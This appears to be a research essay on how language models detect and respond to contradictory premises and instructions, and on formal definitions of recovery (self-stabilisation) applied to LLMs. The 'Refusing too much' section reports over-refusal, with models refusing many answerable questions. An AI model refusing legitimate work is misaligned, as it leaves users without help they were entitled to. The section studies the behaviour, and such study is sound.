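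Even a low false-positive rate matters, because most real inputs probably contain no conflict. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to check tax cases for contradictions. It flagged 77.2% of the contradictory cases and 5.5% of the cases without contradictions. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 cases were contradictory, the model would flag about 77 cases correctly and 545 incorrectly.

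### Four kinds of conflict

Contradictory premises cannot all be true. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a user states that John is taller than Mary and that Mary is taller than John, then asks who is taller. Three small models from different companies all answered "John".

Instructions are neither true nor false, so they need a different test. They conflict if no response could follow them all. *SEIF* (2026), which is about training models to follow instructions, uses this test and distinguishes conflict from difficulty. A tight word limit may be hard to meet, but no text can be entirely lowercase and also contain an uppercase word. *SEIF* also requires that at least one pair of instructions exclude each other, which is too narrow. If a user asks for exactly three sentences, at most ten words per sentence, and at least 50 words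 in total, a response could follow any two of these instructions but not all three. In *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions about videos, 30 of the 100 items contain three instructions that conflict only when taken together.

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt, and these documents may disagree. If one gives a company's revenue as $10 million and another gives $12 million for the same year, at least one is wrong. A model can still answer correctly by saying that the documents disagree and reporting both figures with their sources. Models that don't do this can be swayed by irrelevant details. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open-weight models on biomedical questions and found that reversing the order of a correct document and a contradictory one changed the models' answers and their confidence.

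Finally, a premise can contradict a known fact. "Why is Paris the capital of Germany?" is consistent in itself and conflicts only with the outside fact that Paris is the capital of France. A specification for this kind of conflict therefore has to include a list of facts. It also needs an exception for suppositions, since "Suppose Paris were the capital of Germany" is a reasonable way to begin a question.

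### What the correct response is

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. This is called the principle of explosion. Suppose a prompt says that a shop is open on Sundays, that it is not open on Sundays, and that it sells bread. The first statement implies that the shop is open on Sundays or sells no bread. The second statement rules out the first option, so the shop sells no bread. The same two steps can prove any other statement. Classical logic shows that something is wrong with these premises but does not determine how to answer questions about them.

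The simplest alternative is to abstain whenever the premises conflict. Another, which Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970, is to reason from maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets of premises that would become contradictory if any remaining premise were added. If the premises are that a shop is open on Sundays, that it is not open on Sundays, and that it sells bread, there are two such subsets. Each contains the premise about bread and one of the premises about Sundays. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every such subset, so it accepts that the shop sells bread but not that it is open on Sundays.

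In 1977 Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that receive information from several sources. A statement can be true, false, both or neither, depending on what the computer has been told. If the computer is told that a shop is open on Sundays and also that it isn't, the statement "the shop is open on Sundays" is both true and false. The statement "the shop sells bread" can still be only true, because a contradiction in this logic does not entail every other statement. Logics with this property are called paraconsistent.

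One can also rank the sources by authority and believe the higher-ranked one, or accept the later statement as new information and revise earlier beliefs to fit it. The standard theory of revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its postulates require, among other things, that the revised beliefs include the new statement, that they be consistent unless the new statement contradicts itself, and that all the old beliefs be kept if the new statement is consistent with them.

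A good way to compare these approaches is to ask a question that has nothing to do with the contradiction:

| Approach | Is the shop open on Sundays? | Does it sell bread? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | yes and no both follow | yes and no both follow |
| Abstaining | no answer | no answer |
| Maximal consistent subsets | no answer | yes |
| Belnap's logic | both | yes |
| Ranking by authority | what the higher source says | yes |
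| AGM revision | what the later statement says | yes or no answer |

Abstaining does badly here because nothing in the prompt casts doubt on the belief about bread. The AGM postulates do not guarantee that this belief survives, because when a new statement contradicts the old beliefs, they allow a reasoner to discard everything except the new statement and its consequences.

The approaches that pass also have drawbacks. Twenty unrelated contradictions produce 2²⁰ maximal consistent subsets, or about a million. The subsets also depend on how the text is divided into premises. If "the shop is open on Sundays and sells bread" is a single premise, one of the two subsets leaves it out, so it no longer follows that the shop sells bread. Belnap's logic blocks explosion by disallowing the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". A reasoner who knows that a parcel is in the depot or the van, and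 that it is not in the depot, therefore cannot conclude that it is in the van.

Ranking by authority works only if there is a ranking and the model follows it. Developers train some models to put the operator's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text returned by tools. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that could not both be followed, such as different ways of capitalising the same field names. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72–95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of them. When the operator's instruction came first and a later message contradicted it, every Qwen model followed the operator less than half the time, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator when they acted on either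 instruction. Even a model that follows the ranking perfectly may leave the user unaware of the conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of replies to these two-instruction conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

An assistant that answers people is probably most useful if it points out the contradiction and still answers any question that does not depend on it. More precisely, it should withhold an answer only if the maximal consistent subsets of its input do not all support the same one. Whoever writes the specification must choose whether the model should also mention contradictions that do not affect the answer. Mentioning every one would be tiresome in a long document full of small inconsistencies. The choice has to be explicit because mentioning a contradiction about Sunday opening hours in reply to a question about bread is correct if the specification requires such mentions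 and a false flag if it excludes them.

### A contradiction inside a chain of rules

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested whether 16 open-weight models notice a contradiction that takes some reasoning to find. Each prompt contained a chain of five rules, from "if X₀ then X₁" to "if X₄ then X₅", at least one irrelevant rule, and the statements that X₀ is true and X₂ is false. The model had to answer whether X₅ is true with "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". Random strings replaced the names. The contradiction came either before or after the chain. Because the contradiction concerned X₂ rather than X₅, a model could not find it by comparing the question with the premises.

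Islam and colleagues scored "Indeterminate" as correct. Seven of the models were instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, and nine were reasoning models, which can write out their reasoning first. The table compares some of their scores with results on clean chains of 128 rules, where the right answer was "True":

| Model | Type | Clean 128-step chain | Contradictory five-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
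| gpt-oss:20b | reasoning | 100% | 72.5% |
| deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b | reasoning | 70% | 72.5% |
| gemma-4-e2b | reasoning | 95% | 67.5% |
| deepseek-r1:14b | reasoning | 85% | 52.5% |
| phi4-reasoning:plus | reasoning | 95% | 47.5% |
| mistral-small3.2:24b | instruction-tuned | 100% | 0.3% |
| gemma3:27b-it-qat | instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |

The five smaller instruction-tuned models also scored 100% and 0%. Among the reasoning models, gemma-4-12b-qat scored lowest on the contradictory chains, at 7.5%. The position of the contradiction also affected scores, but the effect differed between models. The distilled Llama model detected 90% of contradictions that came after the chain and 55% of those that came before it, while deepseek-r1:14b did better when the contradiction came first.

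These scores do not show that the instruction-tuned models cannot detect contradictions. Islam and colleagues point out that the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. Every clean chain had the answer "True", so a program that always printed "True" would match the instruction-tuned models' results almost exactly. Those models could also output at most 128 tokens, which left little room to work through the chain.

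Answers other than "Indeterminate" are also defensible. "Indeterminate" is correct for a cautious reasoner, who accepts only what follows from every maximal consistent subset of the premises. There are four such subsets, each leaving out one premise: X₀, the first rule, the second rule, or "X₂ is false". X₅ follows only from the subset that leaves out "X₂ is false". But a reasoner could instead use Belnap's four values and treat each rule as a one-way instruction to mark the "then" part true whenever the "if" part has been marked true. X₂ is then both true and false, the later rules still apply, and X₅ is marked only true. In classical logic, both "True" and "False" follow from the contradiction. A model could therefore detect the contradiction and still answer "True", and the one-word answer would not show that it had detected it. A fairer test would tell the models how to handle conflicts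 and include conflict-free questions whose correct answer is "False" or "Indeterminate".

### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured separately whether models can spot conflicting requirements and whether they tell the user about them. They started with 100 requests, such as writing an email asking for a product demonstration, and had GPT-4o add requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote requirements that contradicted these, such as asking for at least ten sentences in an email that had to have exactly five, and human annotators corrected the results. This produced 864 instructions, each with a single conflict.

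When He and colleagues asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 score, 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 87.3%. The F1 score combines the share of conflicts that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A model that answered "yes" every time would average about 65.6% on these test sets despite its many false flags, well above the 49.4% baseline that He and colleagues give for random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 67.1%, only slightly better than flagging every instruction.

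The models did much worse when He and colleagues simply gave them the instruction to carry out. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote a response without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the six models tested, told the user about them in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in the other 9% it chose a resolution itself and said so.

He and colleagues then added a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification. The table shows how often four models asked, on 100 instructions with one conflict and 100 with none:

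| Model | Conflict, no added prompt | Conflict, added prompt | No conflict, added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the added prompt, none of the models asked for clarification when there was no conflict, but they failed the part of the definition that covers conflicting inputs. With the prompt, they instead failed the part that covers inputs without a conflict.

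Other studies have found the same gap between spotting a conflict and reporting it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized models to adopt two opposing personas at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. Half of their answers to ordinary questions, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses, did not mention the conflict. These conflicts are less strict than those in *ConInstruct*. Even when asked directly, the models called the personas incompatible in only 33% of responses and otherwise mentioned a tension, and a response that sets out both sides might satisfy both personas. The conflicts in *VCIFBench* are strict, and models flagged them in only 60 of 1,000 responses.

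Sadowski and Chudziak show that a model can identify a contradiction when asked but still fail to reject the input, even in tax calculations, where this could cost someone money. They inserted contradictions into 91 tax cases to make 108 new ones. In one, Alice earns $39,212 and files her taxes separately from Bob, but an added sentence says that they file jointly. The models had to return the tax due, or null if the facts did not determine it. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the correct answer to the original case, but named the contradiction when asked in a separate call whether the facts were consistent.

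The four models that were most accurate on clean cases abstained on 0–15% of the contradictory cases and returned the original answer in 63–76%. When asked to check the facts, they flagged 75–83% of the contradictory cases. When a necessary fact was missing, they almost never returned the original answer. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a model cannot complete a calculation without a value it needs, but can continue with either value when two conflict. The required format may also have contributed, since it did not allow a model to return both a number and a warning.

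They then combined the two calls, so that the system gave no answer whenever the check reported a contradiction. All six models they tested now abstained on 71–83% of contradictory cases, and accuracy on clean cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell so little partly because the system ignored the check's other warning, that a fact was missing. The models gave this warning on 80% of clean cases, so a system that acted on both warnings would have refused most of the questions it could answer.

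In a specification, a model flagging a conflict when asked to look for one is a different property from flagging one while doing the task, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### Refusing too much

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested both halves of the definition on questions about supplied documents. They started with questions that leading models could answer and had language models rewrite the question or the documents to introduce a defect. Contradiction was one of six kinds of defect, along with ambiguity, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions that the documents could not support. Each defect came in three strengths. A model should still answer when the defect is mild, but refuse and give the correct reason when it is moderate or severe.

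With a single document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. These figures understate how often models notice that something is wrong, because a refusal with the wrong reason counts as a failure, and models often cited missing information when the defect was something else. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer defects tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

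Training can produce the same trade-off. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model to refuse unanswerable problems and another to compare good and bad reasoning. When the prompt invited abstention, the 14-billion-parameter refusal-trained model scored better on a combined measure of abstention but correctly answered only 68.1% of answerable questions, compared with 84.0% for the comparison-trained model. In a test of smaller models on retrieved documents that disagreed without any consensus, the comparison-trained model abstained 35.1% of the time. An untrained base model abstained 42.1% of the time, but it also abstained on many answerable questions.

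Newer commercial models have been tested mainly on false premises. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports scores on BullshitBench, whose questions rest on nonsensical premises. Across 88 model configurations, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report on its models, gives rates of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on another false-premise test. These scores don't measure how often the same models would reject a sensible question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning raised accuracy by only 2–11% on average on questions that presuppose false claims.

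### Proving that premises conflict

The contradictory chains that defeated so many models are easy for a short conventional program. The method is unit propagation: start from the statements known to be true and apply every rule whose conditions they meet, until nothing new follows or a contradiction appears. On the five-step chain it takes four steps:

| Step | Premise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₀ holds | X₀ is true |
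| 2 | if X₀ then X₁ | X₁ is true |
| 3 | if X₁ then X₂ | X₂ is true |
| 4 | X₂ is false | contradiction |

The table is a proof that the premises conflict, and it identifies the four premises responsible. A system could show these four to the user, who might recognise which one is a mistake. The contradiction matters to the question because the argument for X₅ uses three of them. A contradiction among the irrelevant rules would share no premise with that argument.

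The method is also fast. For each rule, the program counts the conditions it has not yet established. When it establishes a statement, it lowers the count for every rule that has that statement as a condition, and when a count reaches zero, it establishes the rule's conclusion. It handles each condition at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the total length of the rules. William Dowling and Jean Gallier published linear-time algorithms of this kind in 1984. The algorithms work for Horn clauses, which include facts, denials such as "X₂ is false" or "A and B are not both true", and rules of the form "if A and B and C, then D".

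If the program stops without finding a contradiction, the premises are consistent, because they all hold when every statement it derived is true and all others are false. A rule whose conditions are all true has a true conclusion, because the program would have derived it. A rule with a false condition is satisfied automatically. Every denial also holds, because otherwise the program would have reported a contradiction. For premises of this form, unit propagation is therefore a sound and complete verifier of conflict, however long the chain of derivations.

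More expressive premises are harder to check for contradictions. Take "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". They cannot all be true, but unit propagation cannot start because none of them settles A or B alone. A solver has to try a value for A and see what follows. In general, this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Some premises that do not fit the simple form can still be checked quickly. For example, a set of "taller than" claims is contradictory exactly when it contains a loop, which a program can find in linear time.

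The usual way to prove a claim with a solver is to show that the premises and the claim's negation cannot all be true. If the premises already conflict, this method succeeds for any claim, a problem known as explosion. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model, trained to use the solver Z3, that detected such a conflict. When Z3 ruled out both a claim and its negation, the model checked the premises alone and found that they contradicted each other. A system that places a solver in front of a model can check the premises first.

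All of this starts from formal premises that a person or program must translate from ordinary text, and the translation can be wrong. In the tax-case contradictions that Sadowski and Chudziak's models had most trouble flagging, a case mentions a taxpayer's child and also states that the taxpayer has no dependents. Both statements can be true, because under US tax law a child is a dependent only if further conditions hold, such as limits on age. If a translator turned the law into "if someone has a child, they have a dependent", unit propagation would correctly prove a contradiction from that rule, and the system would reject a case that the law allows.

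## Recovery as a mathematical property

The standard mathematical definition of recovery comes from computer networks. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a network self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in. He also required every move from a legitimate state to lead to another legitimate state. Later papers, such as *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025), call these two requirements convergence and closure.

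The arbitrary starting state represents whatever damage a fault has done. A proof of self-stabilisation therefore needs no list of possible faults, but it covers only the time after the last fault.

### The token ring

Dijkstra's example is a ring of machines that share a resource, which a machine may use only while holding a token. A fault can leave several tokens in the ring. The machines then have to return to a single token, although no machine can read the state of the whole ring.

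In the version that Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, analyses, there are n machines, and each stores a number from 0 to n. Machine 0 holds a token if its number equals the last machine's, and it passes the token on by adding 1 to its own number (n becomes 0). Every other machine holds a token if its number differs from its left neighbour's, and passes the token on by copying that neighbour. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine holds a token. When several machines hold tokens, any of them may move next, and the proof has to work for every order of moves. With four machines, one possible run is:

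| Move | Numbers | Machines with a token | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 14 |
| machine 3 copies | 2, 0, 3, 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 |
| machine 2 copies | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1 and 3 | 12 |
| machine 1 copies | 2, 2, 0, 3 | 2 and 3 | 11 |
| machine 3 copies | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 |
| machine 2 copies | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| machine 3 copies | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 8 |
| machine 0 adds 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 7 |

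Closure holds because a move takes a token from one machine and gives at most one token to the next, so the number of tokens never rises. It never reaches zero either, because if machines 1, 2 and 3 all match their left neighbours, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 holds a token.

Convergence follows because four machines cannot hold all five numbers, so at least one is missing at the start, in this case 4. Only machine 0 can introduce a 4, since the others just copy. After that, machine 0 cannot move again until the last machine also has a 4. By then every machine has a 4, so there is a single token.

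It remains to show that machine 0 reaches the missing number if the ring has not already settled. Aspnes uses a potential function, a quantity that drops by at least 1 with every move until the state is legitimate. For four machines, it is 4 times the number of additions machine 0 still needs to reach the missing number, plus 3 if machines 0 and 1 have different numbers, 2 if machines 1 and 2 do, and 1 if machines 2 and 3 do. The potential starts at no more than 22 and cannot go below zero, so the ring settles within 22 moves. For n machines, the limit grows in proportion to n².

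Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Dijkstra thanked a colleague, C. S. Scholten, for showing that an earlier attempt was fallacious. Altisen, Corbineau and Devismes (2017), in *A Framework for Certified Self-Stabilization*, used the proof checker Coq instead of relying on handwritten proofs. Their framework, together with a proof for part of one published algorithm, is about 17,560 lines long.

### The definition applied to a language model

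A language model's state is the text in its context window, plus its environment if it is an agent. A fault is anything that puts the system in a state it should not be in, such as an unlucky token, a wrong tool result, an instruction an attacker planted in a web page, or a hardware error. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes "token storms", in which a hardware fault makes a model repeat one token until it reaches its output limit.

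Choosing the legitimate states is harder. For the assistant that adds up an invoice wrongly and later corrects itself, it is better to require only that the latest total is right than to require that the window contain no wrong total. Under the stricter definition, the state would stay illegitimate after the correction until newer text pushed the wrong total out of the window. The specification should also check the latest total only at the end of a reply, since an unfinished reply may not contain a total yet.

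Some faults destroy the information needed for recovery. If a fault changes the prices on the invoice and there is no other copy, no calculation can restore the right total. The specification therefore has to limit the starting states, for instance to those where the original invoice is intact in a file the assistant can reread.

A model's statement that its state is correct is not enough to show that it is. Aspnes points out that a system generally cannot determine from its own state whether that state is legitimate, because a fault can also set the variable that marks everything as OK. Similarly, a context window can contain both a wrong total and the sentence "I have double-checked the total". A self-stabilising system therefore has to keep repeating its checks instead of relying on a record of them.

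Recovery differs from robustness, which means staying in legitimate states despite faults. Altisen and colleagues call self-stabilisation "non-masking" because users may see errors while the system recovers. Recovering afterwards is of little help if the error is a payment to the wrong account.

One corrected answer is not enough either. If the assistant gives the right total in its fifth reply and the wrong one again in its sixth, it has reached a legitimate state but not stayed there. Starting a new conversation removes the wrong total, but it also removes everything else in the context window, and it does not recall an email the assistant has already sent. Someone also has to notice that a reset is needed, whereas a self-stabilising system recovers without outside help. If a program triggers the resets, the question is whether the model and the program together are self-stabilising.

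### Weaker definitions

Self-stabilisation is a demanding property, and researchers have proposed several weaker or modified versions. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) compares the probabilistic and weak versions with the original and describes k-stabilisation. *Probabilistic Self-Stabilization* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2015) relaxes closure as well as convergence. *Stabilization and Fault-Tolerance in Presence of Unchangeable Environment Actions* (Roohitavaf and Kulkarni, 2015) adds a condition on the steps the system takes while recovering.

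| Version | Convergence | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilisation | every run from any state reaches a legitimate state | always |
| Probabilistic | a run from any state does so with probability 1 | always |
| Weak | at least one possible run from any state does so | always |
| k-stabilisation | every run does so if at most k elements are corrupted | always |
| Becchetti and colleagues | a run from any state does so with high probability | with high probability, over a long period |
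| Safe | every run from any state does so without a forbidden step | always |

Weak stabilisation requires only that recovery be possible, so a weakly stabilising system may never recover. Suppose two machines each store a bit and need their bits to differ so that one can be the leader. Whenever the bits are equal, each machine may flip its own. If only one machine flips, they succeed. If both always flip together, the bits alternate between 0, 0 and 1, 1 forever. Devismes and colleagues fix this by having each machine toss a coin to decide whether to flip its bit. Each round then has a 50% chance that exactly one machine flips, so they eventually succeed with probability 1.

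The same reasoning applies to any system with finitely many states and fixed, nonzero probabilities for its possible moves. If recovery is possible from every state, the system will eventually recover with probability 1. Weak and probabilistic stabilisation are therefore equivalent for a language model that samples its tokens and writes on its own. Greedy decoding allows only one run from each state, so recovery is certain whenever it is possible.

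All of these versions require closure without exception, except Becchetti and colleagues' version. Theirs fits sampled models better because it allows a system to leave the legitimate states occasionally even when no fault occurs. Their example has n balls in n bins. In each round, one ball from every non-empty bin moves to a random bin. A state is legitimate if no bin holds more than about log n balls. From any starting arrangement, the system very probably reaches a legitimate state within a number of rounds proportional to n, and then very probably stays in legitimate states for much longer.

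The other two versions are useful for agents. A limit of k corrupted elements could mean that at most two messages in the window are wrong, which is more realistic than requiring recovery from a window written entirely by an attacker. Safe stabilisation rules out harmful repairs, such as deleting a customer's records to remove an inconsistency.

A specification can combine these ideas. For example, it might require that, from any state with at most two wrong messages, the assistant returns to a legitimate state within 20 replies with probability at least 99%, makes no payment on the way, and then stays in legitimate states for 1,000 replies with probability at least 99%.

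### An argument that every model recovers

The Markov chain of texts seems to offer a proof that every language model recovers, however badly its developers trained it. The argument has four premises:

1. The context window is finite, so there are finitely many states.
2. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero.
3. The model never stops writing, and once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one.
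4. Nothing except the model adds text.

Suppose the window holds K tokens. The model can go from any full window to any other in exactly K steps by writing out the new one, because each token it needs has a nonzero probability of coming next and the K new tokens replace all the old text. There are finitely many windows, so the probabilities of these K-step transitions have a smallest value, ε > 0. In every K steps, the model has at least an ε chance of writing any given window, so with probability 1 it will eventually write it. This includes windows in which the invoice total is right.

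Zekri and colleagues prove more than this. The probability of finding the model in any given window approaches a fixed long-run value that does not depend on the prompt. After n steps, where n is at least K, it differs from that value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down.

But the same argument shows that the model will also eventually write a window in which the total is wrong. If a set of legitimate states excludes even one full window, the model will leave that set with probability 1. Closure can therefore hold only if every full window is legitimate, a case that Dijkstra dismissed as trivial. The theorem still guarantees that, in the long run, the model spends the same share of its time in legitimate states whatever fault it started from. But it does not determine that share, which could be 99% or one in a billion.

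### Testing the premises

Real models do stop, and once a text ends with the end token, any mistake in it is permanent. Probability theorists call such an end state absorbing, because the chain cannot leave it. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) points out that a chain with an absorbing state is never irreducible, meaning that some states are unreachable from others. Different prompts can then lead to different finished texts. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, avoid this by treating a model as a process that can continue after the end token. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead gives each agent run two absorbing states, success and fatal failure, so an agent has to recover before its run ends.

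Truncated sampling breaks the premise that every token is possible. Suppose a decoder discards any token with a probability below 5%, and a model that writes only 0s and 1s gives another 0 a probability of 98% whenever the text ends in 000. After 000, the decoder always discards 1, so the model writes zeros forever. Truncation also makes closure possible, because the model can never leave the legitimate states if the decoder discards every token that could lead out of them. A proof therefore has to show whether truncation traps the model in good states or bad ones.

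Greedy decoding takes this to the extreme, since every state has only one successor. With finitely many states and no end token, the text must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself. Zekri and colleagues' toy model shows what this means for recovery. They trained it on a string in which each digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 if it is odd. (The paper prints 0 for both cases, evidently a slip.) A greedy model that had learned this rule perfectly would have four separate loops:

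| Loop | Text it produces |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0000… |
| 111 | 1111… |
| 010, 101 | 010101… |
| 001, 011, 110, 100 | 00110011… |

If only 000 is legitimate, the model never recovers from any of the other seven full windows. Closure, on the other hand, holds perfectly.

In a conversation, users also add text. This does not fit the usual idea of a fault, because faults are assumed to stop long enough for the system to recover, and users don't stop. Roohitavaf and Kulkarni distinguish such an environment from faults, using the example of a pressure cooker whose heat is always on. The pressure should be below 4. At 4 or 5, a vent lowers it by 1 in each step, and at 6 a safety valve opens and brings it below 4. If the heat acts after every step of the vent, the pressure can alternate between 4 and 5 forever. If something blocks the vent, the cooker recovers only because the heat raises the pressure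 to 6, which opens the safety valve.

A user may likewise start a recovery by writing "That total looks wrong", or undo one by sending another invoice with a wrong price. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) states that, in general, stabilisation fails if the environment disturbs the system more than the system can compensate for. A proof of recovery in a conversation therefore needs an assumption about the user. The long-run theorem makes no such assumption because it applies only to a model writing alone.

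### How long recovery could take

Even when all four premises hold, the bound is useless for real models. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, there are T^K full windows. The probabilities of reaching them in K steps add up to 1, so the smallest, ε, is at most 1/T^K. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, 1/T^K is about 10^−4699, and the model would have to generate more than 10^4701 tokens before the bound fell to one half. Zekri and colleagues illustrate their bound with ε = 10⁻⁶, which is impossible for a vocabulary of 50,000 if the window holds two or more tokens.

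A model can recover quickly even when the bound is huge. If a model chooses every token uniformly at random, then after 1,000 tokens nothing is left of its prompt, and every window has exactly its long-run probability. Yet ε is 1/T^K for this model too, so the bound is still more than 10^4701 tokens. The bound therefore can't be used to tell whether a model recovers from a fault immediately or, in practice, never.

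The actual speed depends heavily on temperature. Zekri and colleagues' toy model settled into its long-run behaviour after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but had not settled after a million steps at temperature 0.2. This is because, under the softmax formula, a probability of 1% for the less likely digit at temperature 1 becomes about 9% at temperature 2 but only about one in ten billion at 0.2. A model at low temperature therefore behaves almost like a greedy one and can stay in one loop for a very long time before a rare digit moves it to another.

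Sana and Wolf (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, prove a similar contrast for models that fill in blanks. They study a process that repeatedly picks a word in a text and has the model replace it. At high temperature, if the words influence one another only weakly, the effect of the starting text fades in a number of steps roughly proportional to n log n for a text of n tokens. At low temperature, under a different condition, the process takes exponentially long to leave a "semantic basin", a group of texts with related content. The theorems don't carry over directly to chatbots, because these models don't write from left to right, but they show that a process can be certain to leave a bad region and still take far too long.

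### A two-state example

A much smaller chain makes it easier to see what recovery depends on. Suppose an assistant is always in one of two states, legitimate or in error. In each step, it moves from legitimate to error with probability 1%, the failure rate, and from error to legitimate with probability 20%, the recovery rate. A legitimate spell then lasts 100 steps on average, and recovery takes 5. The assistant is therefore legitimate for 100 steps out of every 105, or 95.2% of the time. In general, the long-run share is

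recovery rate / (failure rate + recovery rate)

Either halving the failure rate or doubling the recovery rate raises the share to 97.6%. The first change makes errors rarer and the second makes them shorter, so the better choice depends on whether even a brief error does harm.

This assistant narrowly misses the recovery deadline in the combined specification above. An error lasts more than 20 steps with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and the limit was 1%. The assistant misses the closure requirement, which is to stay legitimate, by far more. Although it is legitimate 95% of the time in the long run, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Raising that chance to 99% would take a failure rate of about 0.001% per step, a thousand times lower than the current rate.

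The two-state chain also assumes that every error can be corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third, absorbing state for failures that end a run. In its example, an error enters with probability 3% per step and becomes a failure with probability 5% per step. If the agent never corrects errors, a run has about an 11% chance of surviving 100 steps. A recovery rate of 20% raises this to 59%, and a rate of 50% raises it to 77%. But every such agent eventually fails, so a specification has to set a time limit.

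A single recovery rate can be misleading too. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives syntax errors and errors of meaning separate rates, because the software that runs a tool call rejects bad syntax but runs a well-formed wrong command without reporting an error. Suppose the software rejects 80% of errors, which then have a recovery rate of 50% per step, while the other 20% go unreported and have a rate of 2%. Recovery takes an average of 2 steps for the rejected errors, 50 for the unreported ones, and 11.6 overall. The unreported errors account for 86% of the time in error.

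### When errors make recovery harder

The recovery rate may also fall as errors accumulate, because each error stays in the context and influences what the model writes next. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that a step off an agent's usual successful path raises the probability that the next step is also off the path by 22.7 percentage points.

Suppose the recovery rate starts at 20% and depends on how many steps the error has lasted. The table compares a constant rate with one that falls in proportion to the number of steps (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on) and one that halves at every step (20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on):

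| Recovery rate | Still in error after 10 steps | Still in error after 1,000 steps | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 11% | practically 0% | 0% |
| falls in proportion | 54% | 22% | 0% |
| halves at every step | 65% | 65% | 65% |

If no single rate reaches 100%, recovery is certain exactly when the sum of the rates over all future steps is infinite. Meister and colleagues use the same fact to decide whether a model is certain to produce its end token. The rates in the middle row have an infinite sum, so recovery is certain, but the sum grows so slowly that the average recovery time is infinite. The rates in the bottom row add up to only 0.4, so recovery is not certain.

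In a model that meets the four premises, the rate cannot keep falling forever, because it depends only on the text in the window and there are finitely many possible windows. So the 65% would also recover eventually, though it might take astronomically long.

A system can accumulate so many uncorrected errors that it is unlikely to recover. Suppose that at each step an assistant's chance of making a new error is 1% plus 3 percentage points for each uncorrected error. Its chance of correcting an error is 20% when there is only one and falls by 2 points for each additional error. A new error becomes more likely than a correction once there are five uncorrected errors. An assistant that starts with one error has a 99% chance of clearing all its errors before it accumulates ten. The chance is 79% if it starts with three errors and 32% if it starts with five. Any guarantee that such a system will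 recover within a useful time must therefore limit the number of errors in the starting state, as k-stabilisation does.

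## Whether models return to acceptable behaviour in practice

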